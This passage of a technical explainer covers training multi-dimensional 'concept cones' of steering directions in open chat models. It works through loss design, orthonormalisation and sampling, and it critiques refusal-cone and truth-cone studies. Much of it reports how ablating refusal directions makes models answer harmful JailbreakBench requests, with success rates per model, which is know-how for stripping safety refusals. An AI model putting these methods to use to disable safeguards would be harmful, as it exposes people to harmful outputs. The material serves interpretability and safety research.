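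The retain weight needs more care. In Qwen2.5 3B, raising it to 4 reduced the side effects on general benchmarks with little loss of control over refusal. Above 4, control dropped sharply. These thresholds were each measured on one model and only for refusal, where the cross-entropy covers whole passages, so they may not transfer to single-word answers. A sensible approach is to try several retain weights and plot the success rate against the change on unrelated prompts.

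### Optimising one direction for refusal

Before turning to cones, Wollschläger and colleagues used the three losses to train a single refusal direction in each of seven models. They kept the layer and the value of α from the difference in means, so the two methods differed mainly in the direction.

The two directions controlled refusal about equally well. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, ablating the difference in means had an average success rate of 72.1% across the seven models, and ablating the trained direction had 71.9%. Subtracting them instead gave 65.9% and 69.9%, respectively. Training did not include subtraction, so this suggests that the trained directions also work at negative values of α. Adding the trained direction also made most models refuse harmless requests slightly more reliably than adding the difference in means did.

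The side effects differed more. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on common misconceptions, where ablating the refusal direction had reduced performance the most.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means ablated | Trained direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
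| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Training reduced the damage in every model, by 40% on average, but hardly at all in Qwen2.5 3B. On tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, both methods usually changed the score by less than two points, and the trained direction usually changed it less than the other method did.

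Some advantage was to be expected, because the retain loss directly penalises side effects, which computing a difference in means does not. But the benefit carried over to TruthfulQA, which was not in the training data. Training also allows more freedom in choosing the layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one difference in means, across all layers and token positions, induced refusal reliably with acceptably small side effects.

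*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that trained interventions generally had stronger effects and fewer side effects than methods without training. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The difference in means needed far fewer examples than several of the trained methods, so it is still a good method to try first.

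One of the 23 methods trains a vector only to reproduce example responses. In the 2B model, it raised the score for expressing a concept by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.31 for the difference in means. It also reduced fluency more, by 0.35 compared with 0.26, so optimisation alone doesn't guarantee smaller side effects. The smaller side effects in the refusal experiments may come more from the retain loss than from gradient descent.

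Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same targets, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They suggest using more varied targets, or reinforcement learning in which a judge model scores the responses. The problem is probably worse for true/false judgements, where every direction has to produce the same two words. A search could return several orthogonal directions that all work by making the model more likely to output "Yes".

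## Training the basis vectors

To find a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues apply the three losses to many directions from the same cone and adjust its edges together. For a cone with k edges, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with k random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost orthogonal already.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample some directions from inside the cone.
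3. Compute the weighted sum of the three losses for each sampled direction, and average the results.
4. Do the same for the k edges, and add this second average to the first.
5. Move all the edges one gradient step in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Make the edges orthonormal again with the Gram–Schmidt procedure.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling, then choose one basis from the last 20 rounds.

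Wollschläger and colleagues use 16 sets of prompts per round and sample 16 directions for each set, for a total of 256 directions. Three losses are computed for each direction and also for the cone's edges, so a five-dimensional cone needs roughly a thousand runs of the model per round. Few rounds are needed, though. There was enough training data for 74 rounds, and training converged before using all of it.

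The optimiser, AdamW, is a variant of gradient descent that at first moves every entry of a vector by about the learning rate, here 0.01. Across 5,120 entries, this moves the vector by about 0.7, enough to turn an edge of length 1 by some 35 degrees. The learning rate drops when the loss stops improving, so later steps are smaller.

The search starts from random vectors but still depends on the difference in means. In the refusal experiments, that direction determines the layer, the strength α and the target texts. The search for true/false judgements depends on it less, because the targets are just "Yes" and "No".

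### Gram–Schmidt by hand

A gradient step usually leaves the edges with the wrong lengths and no longer at right angles. Gram–Schmidt repairs both by going through the vectors in order. It rescales the first to length 1. From each later vector, it subtracts the components along all the vectors already processed, and then rescales what is left:

uᵢ = bᵢ − (q₁ᵀbᵢ)q₁ − … − (qᵢ₋₁ᵀbᵢ)qᵢ₋₁, and qᵢ = uᵢ / ‖uᵢ‖

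The vectors q₁, …, qₖ are the new edges.

If a cone in three-dimensional space has the first two axes as its edges, and the behaviour depends partly on the third axis, the gradient step moves both edges towards it.

| | First edge | Second edge | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| After the gradient step | (1, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.8, 0.75) | 0.56 |
| After Gram–Schmidt | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.36, 0.8, 0.48) | 0 |

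After the gradient step, the first edge has length 1.25, and dividing it by that length gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). The second edge, (0, 0.8, 0.75), has a component of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 along this new vector. Subtracting 0.45 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (0.36, 0, 0.27) from the second edge leaves (−0.36, 0.8, 0.48), which already has length 1.

The result depends on the order of the edges, because the first edge keeps its whole new direction while the second loses whatever it shared with the first. If Gram–Schmidt had started with the second edge, that edge's third number would have been 0.68 and the first edge's would have been 0.35. Processing the edges in a different random order each round would even out this effect.

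Orthonormal edges also can't all align closely with the same direction, because their squared cosines with it can't add up to more than 1. If only one direction matters and the first edge has a cosine of 0.9 with it, the second can have a cosine of at most 0.44.

In their study of truth in Gemma 2 9B, Yu and colleagues found that the first edge of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, while every later edge had a cosine below 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. Training alone is very unlikely to produce values this close to zero, since two unrelated directions in that model would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The code probably removed the difference in means from the later edges. If so, the near-zero cosines result from a constraint on the search and are not evidence about how the model represents truth, so they don't support the study's conclusion that the difference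 in means captures only one facet of it.

### Why the edges need joint training

Requiring vectors to be orthogonal is a common way to keep them from converging on the same direction. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) imposes this constraint on vectors that steer several responses to the same prompt, so that each response is steered in a different direction. But orthogonality doesn't ensure that mixtures of the vectors also produce the behaviour.

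In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding fixed vectors to a model could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained one vector per layer until convergence, froze that set, and trained the next set with a projection after every optimiser step to keep it orthogonal to the first. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% on a science benchmark and the eighth reached 62.0%.

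*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a write-up of a 2024 project, reports many more orthogonal vectors with similar effects. Averaging the first 20 of them did not produce an effective steering vector, so they can't all be edges of one concept cone. The cone algorithm penalises this outcome by also computing the loss on mixtures of the vectors, which a search that trains each vector alone does not do.

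### Why the edges get their own loss

Wollschläger and colleagues report that adding a separate loss on the cone's edges to the loss on samples from the whole cone makes training more stable and improves the worst directions in the cone.

A simple case shows why the cone's edges, which are its basis vectors, tend to fail first. Suppose the effect of adding a direction is proportional to its dot product with some vector w inside the cone. If w has coefficients w₁, …, wₖ and the direction has coefficients s₁, …, sₖ, this dot product is s₁w₁ + … + sₖwₖ. For members of the cone with length 1, the sum is never smaller than the smallest wᵢ, which is its value for the weakest edge, so no member has a weaker effect than that edge.

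In that case, training the edges alone would be enough for addition, since every mixture of them would work at least as well as the weakest edge. The samples are for behaviours that don't follow this rule, like the toy example in which two directions each worked but the direction halfway between them did not.

The sampled loss also trains individual edges poorly. Each edge receives the sampled direction's gradient multiplied by that edge's coefficient in the mixture. The edges therefore tend to move the same way, and Gram–Schmidt then undoes much of this shared movement. Adding a separate loss for each edge gives it a gradient based on its own performance.

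If the two averages are of similar size, each edge of a five-dimensional cone accounts for about a tenth of the total loss, even though only about 0.5% of random members lie within 20 degrees of it.

### Sampling the cone

Wollschläger and colleagues sample unit vectors uniformly from the cone, so equal areas of its curved surface are equally likely to be sampled. One way is to draw k numbers from a standard normal distribution, drop any minus signs, divide the numbers by the length of the vector they form, and use them as coefficients for the cone's k edges. The edges are orthonormal, so the weighted sum also has length 1.

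Two simpler methods sample some parts of the cone more often than others. For k = 2, the unit vectors in the cone form a quarter circle, and each has a unique angle θ from the first edge. Uniform sampling makes every angle equally likely.

The first alternative is to draw convex combinations, in which the coefficients add up to 1, and then normalise. With coefficients 1 − t and t, and t uniform between 0 and 1, the samples start out evenly spread along the straight line between the tips of the two edges. The middle of that line is closest to the origin, so a short stretch there covers a wider angle, and fewer samples fall on each degree. The density at angle θ is

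1 / (sin θ + cos θ)²

which is 1 at either edge and ½ at the centre. This method favours the edges two to one.

The second alternative is to draw each coefficient uniformly from 0 to 1 and normalise, as Yu and colleagues do in their test. With two basis vectors, the samples are spread evenly over a square before normalisation. Consider thin slices of the square that start at the origin and have equal angles. A slice along an edge has length 1, and a slice along the diagonal has length √2. The area of a slice is proportional to the square of its length, so this method samples directions near the centre of the cone twice as often as directions near its edges.

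The last column of the table shows the success rate each method would give for the same imaginary cone, in which a direction works only if it is at least 15 degrees from both edges.

| Sampling method | Density at edge : centre | Within 15° of an edge | Within 15° of the centre | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the arc | 1 : 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Convex combinations, normalised | 2 : 1 | 42% | 27% | 58% |
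| Uniform coefficients, normalised | 1 : 2 | 27% | 42% | 73% |

With uniform coefficients, the sampling density at the centre of a cone with k edges is k to the power k/2 times the density at an edge, which gives the factor of 56 for five edges. Sampling 256 directions uniformly from a five-dimensional cone puts around seven within 20 degrees of an edge. Sampling the coefficients uniformly instead puts only 0.5% of directions there, so a test with 64 samples has about a 70% chance of containing none.

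The bias is reversed if a cone fails at its centre, where uniform coefficients put the most samples. The truth study measures success by a forced choice between two words, while the refusal study uses a judge model to assess whole responses, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Anyone who still has the individual results can correct for the sampling by weighting each normalised sample by its largest coefficient raised to the power k. This recovers the uniform average, but with few samples near the edges, the corrected average will be noisy. Testing each edge separately takes only k more directions and is more informative.

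### Choosing the final basis

The loss still fluctuates at the end of training, so the last basis isn't necessarily the best. Wollschläger and colleagues search the last 20 bases for one in which every edge mediates refusal. They extend a selection procedure from Arditi and colleagues that discards a direction if it fails to induce refusal or changes the output on harmless prompts too much.

If no basis passes, the algorithm returns the one whose sampled members suppress refusal best. This fallback is reasonable for comparing dimensions, but the algorithm therefore always returns k vectors, even when some of them don't work. So a published basis is evidence of a k-dimensional cone only after someone has checked the cone's edges.

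For true/false judgements, the equivalent is to test every edge of the last 20 bases on statements outside the training set. Each edge should flip answers in both directions and keep divergence below the limit of 0.1 used by Yu and colleagues. The final success rate should come from a third set of statements, because picking the best of 20 noisy scores overstates how well the chosen basis works.

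### When training goes wrong

A common failure to look for is an edge that does nothing. Suppose a toy behaviour appears when the first number in the residual stream exceeds 1, and the cone's edges are the first two axes. Starting from (0, 0, 2) with α = 4, the second edge has no effect, but any mixture within 75 degrees of the first edge produces the behaviour. Sampling directions uniformly from the cone therefore gives a success rate of 84%, and sampling coefficients uniformly gives 87%. The failure is obvious from the edge's own losses, because the addition and ablation losses stay at their no-intervention values and the retain loss is close to zero.

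A dead edge can mean that the model has no cone of that dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this explanation for a plateau in Gemma 2 2B, where the success rate, using the best of several sampled directions for each prompt, stopped improving after four dimensions. But a search that got stuck would produce the same plateau, so it is worth restarting from several random bases before concluding that no larger cone exists.

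In other cases every edge has some effect, but the cone works reliably only near its centre. A plot of success against the angle from the centre would show this, as would edges that score well below the sampled average. For addition, the cause may just be a low α, since an edge can need up to √k times the strength to match the centre's effect. Raising α can't help with ablation, so if the edges fail there, the experimenter should try a smaller k.

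Separate training runs can also produce different vectors. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions with an extra independence requirement, the results varied so much that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that performed best on validation prompts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to convey to Gemma 3 12B what a code-named function computes, and the vectors from five runs had low cosine similarity with each other.

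The difference in means is much more stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recomputed it from random subsets of the data for 36 behaviours. For most of them, the vector from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs.

Two runs may describe much the same region with different basis vectors, so a difference in vectors doesn't necessarily mean that a run failed. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), a second random seed produced broadly the same concepts but a different number of basis vectors, some of them more specific than before. Cai and colleagues found that their directions stayed fairly consistent when they changed the training set-up.

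It is better to measure how much of an edge from one run lies in the span of another run's edges. This fraction is the sum of the edge's squared cosines with those edges, and it equals 1 if the edge lies entirely within the span. For unrelated directions it averages k/d, where k is the number of edges in the span and d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. That is about 0.3% for five edges in Qwen2.5 1.5B. If the overlap is near that level but both cones pass the tests, the model probably has more working directions than either cone contains, and there is little reason to interpret either set of edges.

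A low score can mean that the steering was too weak or that it was strong enough to make the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a response only if it both shows the behaviour and is coherent. At a low strength, all 313 responses were coherent but only one showed the behaviour. At high strengths the rate was also low, but the output had degenerated. More steering might help when the steering is too weak, but would make degenerated output worse.

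Setting α relative to the activations helps. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, so it adjusts to each layer automatically, and tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After training, Wollschläger and colleagues added 64 vectors sampled from the cones in Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths, which also checks whether the behaviour grows steadily with α.

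General benchmarks can miss the damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B's text had begun to lose coherence, but its score on an instruction-following test did not reveal this. Having a judge model read the responses is safer, provided it has suitable instructions. In their work on the dimensionality of refusal, Wang, Miehling and colleagues told their judge to reject text that repeats a sentence at least four times or is largely unreadable, but not text that is only incorrect. True/false experiments need the same distinction, because a successful intervention makes the model give wrong answers. The judge also needs free text to read, which an experimenter can get by asking the model to explain its answer instead of restricting it to "Yes" or "No".

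## Deciding how many dimensions the cone has: the refusal results

The training algorithm takes the number of edges, k, as an input and returns k vectors whether or not the model has a cone of that dimension. So the experimenter trains a separate cone for each k, starting at 1, and tests many sampled members of each. The dimension is the largest k at which every sampled member still works.

### Averages and weakest members

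Suppose an experimenter trains two cones of the same dimension and ablates ten sampled members of each.

| | Success rates of the ten members (%) | Mean | Median | Lowest | Members above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone A | 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 | 70 | 70 | 66 | 10 of 10 |
| Cone B | 8, 12, 84, 84, 85, 85, 85, 85, 86, 86 | 70 | 85 | 8 | 8 of 10 |

With a cutoff of 50%, only A qualifies as a concept cone, because the definition requires every member to work and two of B's barely do. B fails even though its mean equals A's and its median is higher. The experimenter should choose the cutoff before looking at the results, since B would also qualify with a cutoff of 5%.

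The lowest score is a noisy statistic. If every member of a cone had a true success rate of 70%, and the experimenter scored each one on its own 100 prompts, the lowest of 256 scores would typically be about 57% by chance alone. Scoring all members on the same prompts reduces this effect. The lowest score also tends to fall as more members are sampled, so a fair comparison between cones needs the same number of sampled members from each.

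A low percentile is steadier. About 13 of 256 scores lie below the 5th percentile, so one score that is low by chance hardly changes it. But the percentile can miss failures near the edges, so each edge must still be scored separately.

If none of 256 uniformly sampled members fails, part of the cone may still fail, but the experimenter can be 95% confident that this part is less than about 1.2% of the cone. With 64 members, the limit is about 4.6%.

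Removing one edge from a working five-dimensional cone leaves a working four-dimensional one, because every member of the smaller cone also belongs to the larger. If the success rate collapses at some number of dimensions and recovers at a higher number, this therefore suggests that the search failed at the lower number. In the truth study by Yu and colleagues, for example, the average success rate for Qwen2.5 3B was 45% at two dimensions and 79% at four.

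In such a case the experimenter can build a smaller cone from the larger one. Given edges b₁ to b₄, the vectors (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2 are orthogonal and have length 1. All their non-negative mixtures lie within 45 degrees of the larger cone's centre, whereas the original edges are 60 degrees from it. If the four-dimensional cone works well near its centre, this two-dimensional cone is a good candidate and needs no further training.

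### Refusal in seven models

Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of up to five dimensions in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless requests, with the same learning rate and loss weights for every model. They then ablated 256 sampled members of each cone, one at a time, and a judge model scored the responses to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

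For each model, the table gives the width of the residual stream and the success rates for a single trained direction, which is the starting point for the model's cones.

| Model | Width | Success rate without intervention (%) | Success rate with one direction ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 2.5 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.3 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 2.9 | 80.3 |
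| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 8.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 9.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 4.9 | 75.7 |

Wollschläger and colleagues report refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all seven models, but their boxplots of the 256 scores support a weaker claim. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest members become clearly worse at five dimensions, so four is the better choice by the weakest-member criterion. The team used the four-dimensional cone in its further experiments on that model for this reason.

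In all four Qwen2.5 models, the weakest members get significantly worse as the dimension rises, and faster in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues set no cutoff for when a member has failed, so these results can't be turned into one agreed dimension per model. "Up to five" is better read as the range they searched with some success than as the number of dimensions in each model's cone.

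Members of the same cone also succeed on partly different prompts, so two members with equal scores are not interchangeable.

All 256 samples in a boxplot come from one trained basis. They show how much members of that cone differ, but a second training run might have found a better or worse cone. This matters most when comparing models whose results differ only slightly.

### Inducing refusal and suppressing it

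The addition test gave higher dimensions than the suppression test. In the Qwen2.5 models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that nearly all the sampled directions still induced refusal at dimensions where many no longer suppressed it. A cone's dimension is the smaller of the two results, so testing only addition would have overestimated it.

A toy model shows how the two limits can differ. Suppose refusal depends only on the component of the activation along the cone's centre. This component is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when the component is above a threshold t. The experimenter adds directions with α = 1, the difference in this component between harmful and harmless prompts.

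Adding an edge to a harmless prompt raises the component to 1/√k, which is enough if k is less than 1/t². Ablating an edge on a harmful prompt lowers the component to 1 − 1/k, which is enough if k is at most 1/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Largest k for addition | Largest k for ablation | Dimension of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

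All four rows are for a model with a single refusal direction. Addition allows more dimensions when the threshold is low, and ablation allows more when it is high. The Qwen2.5 results look like the low-threshold case, in which the model needs only a small push to refuse.

The limit for addition also depends on α. In the toy model, doubling α allows four times as many dimensions. Ablation has no strength to adjust, so its limit is easier to compare between studies.

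Part of the measured asymmetry may come from the scoring. Wollschläger and colleagues scored additions by searching the response for common refusal phrases, but they scored ablations by having the judge model evaluate the whole answer, so avoiding those phrases was not enough. The loss weights are an unlikely explanation, because training gave ablation five times as much weight as addition.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite asymmetry in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered Llama 2 chat models of three sizes on multiple-choice questions about harmful requests. At every size, subtracting the refusal vector changed the answers more than adding it did. They suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, which left little room for an increase. The cone study added its refusal directions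 on harmless requests, where refusal had plenty of room to increase, so the asymmetry probably depends partly on how much the model refuses before steering.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) takes five directions in Qwen 3 8B from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Removing several together suppressed refusal much better than removing only the main one. But when Winninger added them one at a time, only the main direction induced refusal reliably. The second worked on some prompts and soon produced garbage, and the other three had little or no effect. Winninger does not rule out an implementation error. Unlike the cone algorithm, the classifier also had no training signal for inducing refusal.

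Addition may also be a poor way to distinguish between directions. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and the cosine similarities between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Steering with any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, while ablation showed that several components of refusal remained. The dimension count from ablation is therefore more informative for refusal, even when it isn't the smaller of the two.

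### A partial replication on newer models

The project page at the Technical University of Munich states that "larger models exhibit higher cone dimension", which is a firmer claim than the paper makes. The evidence is four models from one family. Winninger later repeated the cone training on three Qwen 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B, as a baseline for a faster method. A cone search took hours on a laptop graphics card, while the faster method took seconds.

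Winninger removed all of a cone's edges together instead of testing sampled members. The table shows the share of harmful prompts for which the model stopped refusing and gave a harmful answer.

| Model | No intervention (%) | Difference in means ablated (%) | One trained direction (%) | Three edges together (%) | Five edges together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 | 72 | 72 |
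| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 | 78 | 79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 | 28 | 34 |

With one direction, the success rate in Qwen2.5 7B was 67%, close to the 69% in the original study despite different prompts and judges. The columns for three and five edges are weak evidence about cone dimension, because removing a whole span can succeed even if removing some of its members individually fails. Removing five edges instead of one raised the success rate by 11 points in Qwen 3 8B and by 3 to 5 points in the other three models.

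The single-direction column is a fair test of a one-dimensional cone, and it shows the opposite trend with model size. Success falls from 76% in the smallest Qwen 3 model to 23% in the 8B model. At a 50% cutoff, this search found no refusal cone of any dimension in Qwen 3 8B.

Winninger nevertheless concludes that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. With the faster method, removing one direction from Qwen 3 8B succeeded on 20% of prompts and removing five succeeded on 73%. This differs from the finding that larger models have higher-dimensional cones, because Winninger counts how many directions an experimenter has to remove together, much as Wang and colleagues do with their steering subspaces. If suppressing refusal takes three directions at once, no single direction passes the ablation test and there is no cone.

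The replication has weaknesses that could explain the low numbers. Winninger compressed the models to 4 bits per weight, which may have made the search harder. Winninger also switched off the Qwen 3 models' reasoning for cone training, but let them write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering in the evaluation. Directions that control the first word of a direct answer may not control a refusal that comes after a long chain of thought. The smallest model is also a poor reference point, since removing five random directions raised its success rate from 22% to 45%.

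The available computing power was not enough for a cone search in Qwen 3 14B. The faster method reached only 19% with five directions, so it isn't clear whether refusal in that model has more dimensions or the method stopped working.

### Explaining the size trend

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves room for more orthogonal directions that control refusal. But five edges take up only 0.3% of the 1,536 dimensions even in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so a lack of space can't be what limits their number. For width to matter, it would have to increase the number of directions that the later layers respond to.

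The single-direction results also count against this explanation. One direction fits in a residual stream of any width, yet its success rate rises from 53.5% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 75.7% in the largest. The cones in the smaller models therefore start from a lower success rate. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the single-direction success rate each cone keeps as its dimension grows.

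*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured which parts of the residual stream grow with width in 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda divided the stream into a small part, made up of the predicted token's direction and the directions along which prompts differ most, and a much larger remainder. On prompts with one-word answers, the small part had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every model, and only the remainder grew with width. If refusal directions act mainly through the small part, extra width should add few of them. However, disturbing the remainder also changed what the models wrote, so wider models could have more usable directions there.

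Training data can change the geometry of refusal while the width stays fixed. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, depending on the run. Labunets compared the runs when each model first refused at least 60% of the questions.

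More varied openings spread the refusal signal over more directions. Labunets measured this with stable rank, which is 1 if all the vectors in a set lie along one line and k if they spread equally over k orthogonal directions. As the stable rank rose, ablating the difference in means suppressed refusal less effectively. A more spread-out signal could therefore make a concept cone harder to find, because each direction in the cone has to suppress refusal on its own. The Qwen2.5 comparison also doesn't separate the effect of width from any differences in how the developers trained each model to refuse.

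The main alternative to the width explanation is that larger models are easier to search. All seven models had the same optimiser settings, but the first step turns an edge by about 35 degrees in the 14B Qwen model and only about 21 degrees in the 1.5B model. Either could be the better step size, and settings that suit one model may produce a poor cone in another.

Experiments on ordinary steering vectors disagree about whether larger models are easier to control. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no further gain above 2.8 billion. Ali and colleagues found the opposite for refusal in Llama 2, where their fitted curve for the peak effect falls from about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.08 at 70 billion. They fitted three constants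 to only three model sizes, so the exact shape of the curve means little.

Both kinds of trend can come from how steering is measured. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, first steered Qwen 3 models with unscaled differences in means at a fixed relative depth, and the effect grew steadily with model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the added vector varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, so the steering strength was not comparable across models.

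When Wu and colleagues scaled the steering vector relative to the activation and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The estimated slope was still positive, and the confidence interval is consistent with a moderate increase. Their result makes the addition experiments for cones hard to compare across models, because those experiments set α to the length of each model's difference in means. Ablation avoids this scaling problem, but a poor choice of layer could still affect the training of the cone.

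The optimisation explanation is the easier one to test. An experimenter could rerun the search in the small Qwen2.5 models with several learning rates and random starts, choosing the layer separately for each model. If the weakest members of their cones then did as well as those in the 14B model, optimisation would explain the trend. If not, the cause could still be width, depth or training, because the models differ in all three.

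Comparing models of equal width would help to separate these. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B both have 3,584 numbers per activation, so width cannot explain any difference between their cones. The Pythia models would allow a complementary comparison, because they differ in width but EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order. However, their depth varies along with their width, and they are not chat models trained to refuse, so the comparison would need another behaviour, such as sentiment.

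## Repeating the procedure on truth, sentiment and toxicity

Wollschläger and colleagues expected their method to work for other concepts "simply by changing the optimization targets". Yu and colleagues tried it on truth, sentiment and toxicity. They found cones of two or more dimensions for truth in four of five models, but none for sentiment or toxicity.

### Truth cones in five models

The statements came from three datasets, on city locations, chemical element symbols and animal classes. Yu and colleagues trained cones of one to five dimensions in each model, then ablated 64 sampled members of each cone, one at a time. They measured the answer switching rate, which is the share of true statements answered correctly before the ablation that the model gets wrong after it. The table gives the average rate over the sampled members, in percent.

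| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

Qwen2.5 7B has the strongest result, an average of 100%, which means that every sampled direction flipped essentially every answer. The search stopped at five dimensions, so the model may have larger cones. An average slightly below 100% still limits how many directions can have low rates. In the five-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 9B, for example, at most three of the 64 sampled directions can have had a rate below 50%.

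The model chooses between two words, so an ablation that made it answer at random would still score 50%. Compared with that baseline, the cones in Gemma 2 2B show little control beyond two dimensions. The refusal search reached four dimensions in the same model, so the number of dimensions seems to depend on the behaviour as well as the model, unless one of the searches did badly.

Qwen2.5 3B recovers after two dimensions, which suggests that the search failed there, and the dip at four dimensions in the 14B model probably has the same cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions capture unrelated features and dilute the effect, but this doesn't explain why the rates recover. They trained on batches of 4, compared with 16 in the refusal experiments, so their gradients may have been noisier.

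In the paper's table, no larger cone does better than the single direction in the same model, although the paper states that more dimensions generally improve the response to the intervention. The one-dimensional column is headed "1 (DIM)", where DIM stands for difference in means, so it isn't clear whether that column contains any trained directions.

Yu and colleagues report no success rates for addition, which is a bigger gap. They trained the cones so that addition turns "No" into "Yes" on false statements, but the switching rate only counts changes after ablation, so the published numbers cover only half of the definition of a concept cone. Refusal was easier to induce than to suppress in the Qwen2.5 models, so the truth cones may well pass the addition test too, but that needs checking.

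The rates also pool the three datasets, which could hide differences between them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth directions specific to one domain steer more effectively than general ones, so a cone might work well on cities and badly on chemical symbols. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they tested on statements outside the training set.

Vicidomini (2026) found that the truth signal concentrates on a single axis when a model knows the facts, and spreads out as its knowledge decreases. Finding five dimensions for such easy facts is compatible with this result, because a cone can have several edges even when the behaviour depends on one direction.

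### Side effects

To measure side effects, Yu and colleagues ablated the truth directions while models responded to 200 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The mean KL divergence from the unmodified model's next-token probabilities was 0.026 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.031 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.038 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.045 for Gemma 2 2B. They give no figure for Qwen2.5 3B.

These are small changes. If two tokens were equally likely, a shift to 61% and 39% would give a divergence of about 0.026, and a shift to 65% and 35% about 0.045. But an average can hide larger changes at a few tokens.

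Low values were also to be expected, because the retain loss had trained the directions on Alpaca instructions and the limit of 0.1 had already removed the worst cones. Yu and colleagues chose test prompts that were unlikely to involve factual disputes, such as summarising and rewriting, so a direction that damaged the model's answers to all yes-or-no questions could easily pass this test. They give only one number per model and don't say which cone dimension it is for.

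### Truth or the word "Yes"

Like the training losses, the switching rates don't show whether the cones control the model's judgement or only the answer "Yes".

The perfect switching rates don't help rule this out. After ablation, Qwen2.5 7B answered "No" to true statements practically every time, so for that model a component of zero seems to mean "No". If true and false statements sat at equal distances on either side of zero along a direction, ablation would put a true statement halfway between them, and the model should be undecided. A truth signal that is present for true statements and missing for false ones would explain the "No" answers, but so would a signal for saying "Yes".

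Reversed questions can separate the two. The table lists the expected answers after adding r while the model processes the false statement "Oslo is in Portugal". In the last two rows, the model answers with arbitrary letters, K if the description fits and L if it doesn't.

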